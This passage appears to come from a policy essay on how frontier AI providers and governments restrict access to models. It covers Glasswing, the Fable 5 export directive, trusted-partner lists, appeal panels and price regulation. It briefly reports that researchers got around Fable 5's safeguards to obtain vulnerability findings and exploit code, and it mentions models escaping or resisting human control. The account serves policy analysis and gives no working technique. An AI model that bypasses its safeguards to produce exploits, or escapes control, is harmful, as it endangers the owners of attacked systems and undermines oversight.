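In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it for defence, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new organisations. OpenAI ran a similar group, called Daybreak, for its own security model.

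Glasswing had a sound purpose, but it gave its partners a commercial advantage. Its partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software, and competitors outside the programme could not use the model. Early access would distort competition less if partners could use the model only to protect systems, not to develop products for sale.

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which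 models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. On the evening of 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to everyone else. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

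Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

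Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk that other public models did not already pose, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In the government's favor, Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that intervention would be reasonable if users could easily bypass those safeguards. The dispute was therefore about whether the bypass gave access to anything that weaker models did not already offer, which an independent laboratory could have checked quickly.

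Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A provider could not tell from that standard what it had to fix.

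OpenAI faced a milder restriction. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that OpenAI was limiting its new model, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. O'Brien reports that there were about 20 partners, none of them named. OpenAI objected to making this process permanent because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said more bluntly that the restriction had no law, process or oversight behind it.

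In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases of this kind. A White House official replied that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were soon competing for trusted-partner status without knowing how to earn it.

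The administration finished its testing framework by 1 August but showed it only to selected companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of this preview, and that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework to be published. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

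On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A general pause is easier to reconcile with a duty to serve than a list of approved customers, because it withholds the models from all competing customers. But a provider could still release a model to selected partners during such a pause, and would then have to justify how it chose them.

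| Restriction | Who chose the customers | What a refused customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Ask again, though Anthropic had no duty to reconsider |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic then cut off everyone | Wait while Anthropic negotiated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, with government approval according to press reports | Wait for the general release |
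| Trusted-partner list | The government according to CNBC, the companies according to the White House | Complain to either, with no right to an answer |
| November pause | Nobody, since the pause applied to all general customers | Wait |

None of these arrangements gave a refused customer an independent appeal. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and American export-control law exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. The disagreement over who chose the trusted partners also lets the provider and the government blame each other for a refusal. A licence should therefore name one body responsible for each refusal. If the government orders a provider to refuse someone, the provider should be able to tell the customer so, even if it cannot give the reason.

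### A procedure for refusing

A provider should have to publish its access criteria before it uses them, including the identity checks, security measures and record-keeping that each level of access requires. It need not reveal how its filters work. The criteria should not include the customer's size or fame, although a well-known bank may be easier to trust than a new one. A rule based on reputation would protect established downstream firms, just as the licence protects established providers.

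The amount of evidence needed for a refusal should depend on what the model can do. Suppose that withholding a model for ten days costs a customer *C*, that misuse could cause harm *H*, and that supplying the customer would raise the chance of that harm during those ten days by *p*. Withholding makes sense if

*p* × *H* > *C*

If *C* is $500,000 and the worst likely misuse is a $10 million fraud, *p* has to exceed 5%, so the provider should need specific evidence against the customer. If the model could help someone start an epidemic that costs $50 billion, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough, and an incomplete identity check would justify waiting.

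Nobody can measure such a small probability, and a provider could exploit that by describing a terrible but far-fetched harm. The formula is still useful for identifying what the parties should argue about. *H* depends on the model's abilities, which testers can examine. *p* covers only the added danger, so it is close to zero if the customer could get the same help from a model that anyone can download. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5. It has also proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. It later published a draft of the scale for comment. A reviewer could use the scale to decide whether a flaw justifies withdrawing a model or only a quick repair.

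The provider should refuse as little as possible. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model answers instead. OpenAI's system can pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Both methods restrict one request without cutting off the company that sent it. A customer that fails the check for access to the most dangerous abilities should still get the strongest version it can safely use.

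A provider should apply the same rules to its own products as it applies to customers. If it considers a model too dangerous for outside coding tools, its own coding tool should not offer the same abilities to the same kinds of user. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the danger is real. A provider that truly fears misuse will accept the restriction on its own sales, but if it mainly wants to hurt a rival, the restriction will cost it revenue too.

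American aviation law offers a useful precedent for the appeal. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend the certificate of an airline or pilot at once if it believes they are an immediate danger. They then have 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60 days.

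An AI customer could have similar rights. The provider would withhold the disputed service immediately and send its evidence to an independent panel within two days. The panel, whose members would need security clearance and the ability to test models, would decide within five more days whether the restriction should continue. The customer would keep any undisputed service. If the risk was serious, the customer would not have access to the model during the review, but the provider couldn't extend the delay by failing to send its evidence.

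If the panel overturns a provider's refusal, it should not automatically make the provider pay for the customer's losses, since that would discourage honest caution. It could reserve penalties for providers that ignored their published criteria, exempted their own products or withheld evidence. The panel should also publish its decisions, without the dangerous details, so that later customers can see how it applies the criteria.

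The European Union's Digital Markets Act contains a comparable exception. A gatekeeper must let rivals' software work with its operating system, but it may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity if it justifies them. A measure fails this test if a milder one would work equally well. In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple must handle requests for access to iPhone features, including by following a more predictable timetable.

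The test suits most refusals to supply a model, and it rightly makes the company that controls access justify its refusal. But the act mainly protects phones and the software on them. A frontier model can injure people who are neither customers nor users, and an operating-system update cannot reverse an attack. The panel should therefore judge whether a refusal was "strictly necessary" by what a reasonable provider knew at the time, not by what the panel learns later. The longer the refusal lasts, the more evidence the provider should have to give.

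### Three disputed refusals

Suppose a provider launches a model that is very good at finding security flaws. It builds the model into its own coding tool but tells a rival toolmaker to wait six months because hackers might misuse it. If both tools screen users the same way and send requests through the same filters, the risk of misuse does not justify the refusal. The provider could instead turn off the flaw-finding features in both tools while it improves the filters. If the rival keeps worse records of its users' activity, the provider could ask for better records and supply the older model until the rival improves them.

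If the provider instead suspected the toolmaker of using the model's answers for distillation, it would need evidence, such as unusual bulk requests, and should first try limiting volume or the use of answers. A planned takeover by another provider, as in Windsurf's case, would not by itself be a safety reason.

An auditor should also test the filters. Suppose the auditor sends the same 10,000 harmless coding requests through both tools, and the filters block 60 from the provider's tool and 300 from the rival's. The provider may have caused this difference unintentionally by tuning its filters on its own tool's requests, but it should still have to correct it, because programmers will blame the rival for the extra refusals.

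The second customer is a six-person biology start-up founded eight months ago. It wants a version of the model with fewer biology restrictions to help design harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. The same knowledge could help someone make a dangerous virus, and the company has no track record to examine. The provider should offer the ordinary model at once and withhold the less restricted one until the company passes a check.

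The check could resemble the American one for work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, which requires laboratories to register and the FBI to screen the people who will have access. An AI authority could verify the start-up's founders, laboratory and biosafety supervision, then issue a certificate that every licensed provider must accept. Without a common certificate, the start-up would have to pass three separate checks, and any provider with its own drug-discovery business could find a reason to fail it. The authority should pay for the checks from licence fees, because a fixed cost of $50,000 would be trivial for a large drug company but could exclude a small one.

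Even with a certificate, the start-up might get access only for named employees and a stated project. If the authority can't verify the company, the refusal stands, even if the founders are honest. The duty to serve covers customers who meet the conditions, and for the most dangerous abilities those conditions have to exclude some innocent people.

The third customer is a reseller with 5,000 business customers. It refuses to name them because the provider also sells directly to businesses and could try to take them. This fear is reasonable, but if nobody can trace a user, a company that one provider has banned could return through the reseller.

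A provider doesn't need a reseller's customer list to act on suspicious use. The reseller could verify each customer's identity, assign it a permanent code, and deposit the names with an independent agency. If the provider saw suspicious activity under one code, it could suspend that code and ask the agency to check whether the same company used others. If the suspicion proved serious, the agency would release the name to the safety authority. The provider's sales staff would never see the list. The US Commerce Department proposed similar identity checks in January 2024 for foreign customers of cloud companies and their foreign resellers.

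If the reseller rejects this arrangement too, the provider may refuse to supply any model for which its criteria require traceable users. It should still sell the reseller any model that anyone can use anonymously elsewhere. Checking identities in advance also limits the damage from a sudden restriction. Anthropic had to cut off every Fable 5 customer in June because it could not tell which were foreign nationals.

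OpenAI has been working with business customers on privacy-preserving detection and on safety controls that the customers operate. Such controls could limit what a provider sees of a rival's business, but the authority would have to test them because a dishonest reseller could switch them off.

### Models the provider keeps to itself

A provider could avoid these disputes, and probably claims under the *Android Auto* ruling too, by not selling its best model. A licence could prevent this by requiring the provider to release every model, but that would be dangerous, because a provider that discovered a serious flaw late in testing would be under legal pressure to sell the model anyway.

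The duty should start when a provider begins using the model commercially. Customers should have no claim to access while the provider is only testing the model or studying its risks. If the provider builds the model into a product it sells, makers of competing products should get access at the same time, unless the safety panel accepts a reason for delay. Giving the model to a few outside companies should also start the duty for similar customers, except where the purpose is security work such as Glasswing's.

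Purely internal use is harder to classify. Suppose a provider's engineers use an unreleased model to write a contract-review product that runs on an older model. Rivals can buy the older model, but they cannot improve their own products as quickly. An electricity company gains no comparable advantage by using its own electricity first. A strict rule would ban providers from using unreleased models to build products that compete with their customers' products, but would still allow safety research and work on the next model.

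An outside inspector could not easily enforce that ban, because engineers may use the same internal system for both kinds of work. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside frontier companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Their job would be to assess safety, but they could also record which departments use an unreleased model and for what. The licensing authority could then send the competition regulator a short report that left out how the model works.

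The regulator might let a provider use an unreleased model in product development for, say, six months. After that, the provider would have to offer it to competing developers under equivalent security rules or stop using it to develop products. This would reduce the advantage of keeping a model internal without forcing the provider to release it to the public. The safety authority would have to regulate internal use in any case, because a model can escape control or leak before anyone outside the company has used it.

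### Whether lower profits make providers less careful

Even if customers accept every safety refusal, a price limit might weaken safety by leaving providers with less money. The best-known evidence for this concern comes from airlines. Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers.

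Good management might have made some of those airlines both profitable and safe, in which case lower profits would not themselves cause accidents. The relationship was also weaker for larger carriers, and licensed AI providers are more like those. Accident rates kept falling after Congress deregulated fares in 1978, even though competition reduced many airlines' profits. Rose's results are still a good reason to watch a provider in financial trouble more closely, particularly the weakest member of the group.

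The evidence from nuclear power is more reassuring. When American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that earned market prices. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared these reactors before and after their sale with reactors that were not sold. She found that safety did not get worse, and that it improved on some measures. The reactors that were sold also produced more electricity.

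One explanation is that good maintenance both prevents accidents and keeps a reactor earning money. The same is partly true of AI, since a provider whose model goes offline because of a security failure loses sales. But if a model helps a customer attack someone else, the victim suffers the harm and the provider may go on selling, so its commercial interest in safety is weaker. Hausman's measures also covered minor events such as fires and unplanned shutdowns, because serious accidents are too rare to compare. Federal inspectors worked at the plants throughout, so the study is better evidence about changing prices under strong safety supervision than about relying on the owner's incentives.

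Price caps can reduce ordinary service quality. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010) studied 78 American electricity companies from 1993 to 1999. Under price caps and similar plans, customers' power cuts lasted longer but did not clearly become more frequent. Where regulators also set quality standards, these offset the increase in length. The results for telephones are mixed, as Abel's were. A price cap on AI should therefore come with enforceable safety standards from the first day.

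Banking provides an argument for leaving providers some rent. Michael Keeley (1990) found that as competition made American bank charters less valuable, banks held less capital and took more risk. An owner with a valuable licence has more to lose from a disaster. Suppose a provider's licence is worth *V* and weakening its safety controls adds a probability *q* of losing it. A provider that cares only about money will weaken them if doing so saves more than *qV*. If *q* is 2% and *V* is $20 billion, that threshold is $400 million. If price control reduces *V* to $5 billion, the threshold falls to $100 million.

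This is a drawback of price control, but high prices are an expensive way to encourage caution. In the example, customers would pay $15 billion in rent to strengthen the incentive by $300 million. A licence worth $20 billion also gives its owner a reason to hide mistakes as well as avoid them. Under a price limit, the authority could restore the original incentive by raising the chance of catching violations from 2% to 8%, or by adding fines for violations, including those that caused no accident. It could also require providers to carry insurance or post a bond against harm to others.

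### Paying for safety through the price

A regulator can protect safety budgets by counting approved safety spending as an allowed cost in the revenue formula. In the earlier pricing example, $500 million a year for testing, security and misuse filters would add 25 cents to the price of a million tokens. If the provider had to return any of that money it did not spend, it would gain nothing by cutting the safety budget.

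If a regulator lets a provider charge customers for safety work, it must make sure the provider can't keep the money it doesn't spend. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by the utility PG&E exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. Auditors working for the state regulator later concluded that PG&E had for years spent less on its gas system than the amounts built into customers' bills. California regulators sometimes put safety money in a "one-way balancing account", from which a utility can't keep unspent funds. An AI regulator should do the same with a provider's safety budget, and should let the provider exceed that budget without permission in an emergency.

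The opposite danger is that a provider will pad its safety budget with ordinary spending if it can recover every dollar of safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it less likely to do something harmful but also makes it a better product. A provider might assign a third of a $3 billion training run to safety and immediately recover $1 billion that it would have spent anyway. If it could add a data centre for "safety research" to its rate base, it might also earn a profit on that spending.

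The regulator could limit automatic cost recovery to easily identified costs, such as outside tests, security staff, customer checks and computing power for misuse filters. Joint costs would stay in the general development budget, where the provider already has to justify them. The safety authority should confirm that a project was worth doing, and the price regulator should check its cost. They could also compare what providers pay for the same test, though a provider with a more dangerous model may need to spend more.

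The authority should give more weight to how well safety controls work than to how much a provider spends on them. A provider that spends $500 million on filters that testers can easily bypass should have to fix them before it sells the model. The authority should keep some of its tests secret and change them often.

Price rules can also discourage a provider from stopping when it should. Some American states once paid utilities more when their nuclear plants ran for a larger part of the year. In 1991 the federal nuclear regulator warned that rewards with sharp thresholds, measured over short periods, could tempt a utility to postpone a shutdown. An AI regulator would create the same temptation if it fined a provider whenever a model was unavailable or refused too many requests. It should suspend those fines while the safety authority supports the pause or the refusals. The provider could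 recover the fixed costs of a pause over several later years, unless its own carelessness caused the pause.

### Why price regulators should not set safety rules

In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen gives a broader reason to keep safety regulation separate from price and access regulation. She argues that utility law deals well with who gets a service and on what terms, but poorly with how companies design the service and what they put into it. For example, customers can have fair access to electricity made by burning coal. Environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act, rather than traditional utility regulation, limited power plants' pollution, and separate rules on critical infrastructure protect the grid from disruption.

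Cohen is mainly concerned with training data. Much of it comes from online platforms that track people and reward certain kinds of content, and Cohen blames it for models that present fiction as fact or produce antisocial answers. Even a perfect non-discrimination rule would only give every customer equal access to a model with these faults. The same argument applies to a model that resists human control or whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

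Cohen also warns that established utilities have resisted redesigning their systems to protect the environment, and that existing rules helped them do so. A closed group of AI providers could likewise resist redesigning its models for safety. If the regulator has approved $20 billion for a model, the provider will want customers to finish paying for it even if researchers discover a safer design. The price regulator may also hesitate, because retiring the model early would raise bills. Neither should be able to keep an unsafe model on sale for these financial reasons.

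The critique leaves open the possibility that one agency could handle both access and safety. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated American railway rates, also enforced an 1893 law requiring railways to fit automatic couplers and better brakes. But Congress had to pass that law separately, because the commission could not have derived a rule about brakes from its power over unfair rates.

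American nuclear power separates safety regulation from economic regulation more clearly. The federal government decides whether a reactor is safe, while states regulate electricity prices and may judge whether a new plant makes economic sense. The Supreme Court upheld that division in 1983, when it let California halt new reactors on economic grounds until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. For frontier AI, the safety authority would decide whether a provider may develop or release a model, and the economic regulator would set the terms of sale. If the economic regulator ordered a provider to serve someone, the safety authority could suspend the order at once. It would have to send its reasons to the same independent panel that reviews the provider's refusals.
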